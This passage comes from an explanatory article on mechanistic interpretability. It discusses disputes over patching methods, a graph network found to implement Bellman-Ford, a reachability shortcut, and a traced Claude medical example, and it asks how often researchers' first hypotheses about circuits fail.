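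The objection about the third unit is sound, and Makelov and colleagues partly anticipated it. They note that the roles in the copying network are arbitrary, because rotating its hidden layer turns the misleading direction into the faithful one. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, so the distinction between the two directions is more meaningful there. The reply also does not undermine the most informative comparison, which is between patching the direction in the MLP and patching the whole MLP. A simple precaution is to patch the whole component as well, and to be suspicious if patching a small part of it has a much larger effect.

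Méloux and colleagues see the dispute as partly about aims, since Wu and colleagues also argue that their method remains useful for predicting and controlling a model. Being able to control a model is not enough to identify its algorithm. Feucht and colleagues used the same method to find where Llama represents months, but they worked in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely.

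### When the expected algorithm turns up

The cases in the table are well known partly because they are surprising, so they can't show how often first hypotheses fail. Researchers also have less reason to write a paper about a network that does what everyone expected, though some have done so.

He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, studied a graph neural network, which processes points joined by lines and updates each point using information from its neighbours. They trained it to find the shortest distance from a starting point to the others. The textbook method for this is the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which repeatedly updates each point's estimated distance d with the rule

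d(v) ← the smallest value of d(u) + w(u, v) over all neighbours u,

where w(u, v) is the length of the line between u and v. Suppose A is 2 from the start and B is 5 from it by a direct line. If the line from A to B has length 1, the estimate for B falls from 5 to 3.

The researchers scored each of the network's 18,240 connections by its effect on the output and extracted a circuit of 10. Nerem and colleagues had predicted the same minimal circuit in earlier theoretical work. On graphs with up to 200 points, the circuit alone had an error of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. Without those 10 connections, the network's error rose to almost 22,000. The network had trained only on graphs with up to six points, so it could not have memorised the answers.

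This confirmation is weak evidence about networks in general, because the researchers had made the expected algorithm very easy to learn. Each layer of the network takes a minimum over neighbours, as Bellman-Ford does, and its two layers correspond to two steps of the algorithm. The training also pushed unnecessary weights towards zero. Nerem and colleagues had already shown that a network trained this way has to learn Bellman-Ford.

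In the same study, He and colleagues trained a network to determine which points could be reached from the start and how far away they were. They expected it to learn breadth-first search, which spreads outwards from the start one line at a time. Instead, the network multiplied its internal distance for each point by about −0.29, added 2.65, and classified the point as reachable if the result was high enough. This works because unreachable points keep a very large starting distance, which makes their result low. The network got every reachability question in the test right, so checking its answers would not have revealed the shortcut.

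Other confirmations come from less constrained networks. Wu and colleagues mention a small network that uses the intuitive method to compare pairs of inputs. It checks each pair and then compares the results, although it spreads these results across many neurons. Sutter and colleagues later got more than 80 per cent interchange accuracy on this task from networks with random weights, but only with non-linear maps.

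Queloz and Beckmann describe a medical example from Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude. Given a pregnant patient's symptoms and asked what else to check, Claude suggested visual disturbances. The trace ran through features for pre-eclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy, as a doctor's reasoning would, although Claude could have relied on words that often occur together. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis.

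To estimate how often first hypotheses fail, researchers would have to choose a set of tasks in advance, record a prediction for each and publish every result. They would also need to train several networks per task, because even a correct account may cover only some of them, as Yip and colleagues found with modular addition. Biderman and colleagues point out that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in its training.
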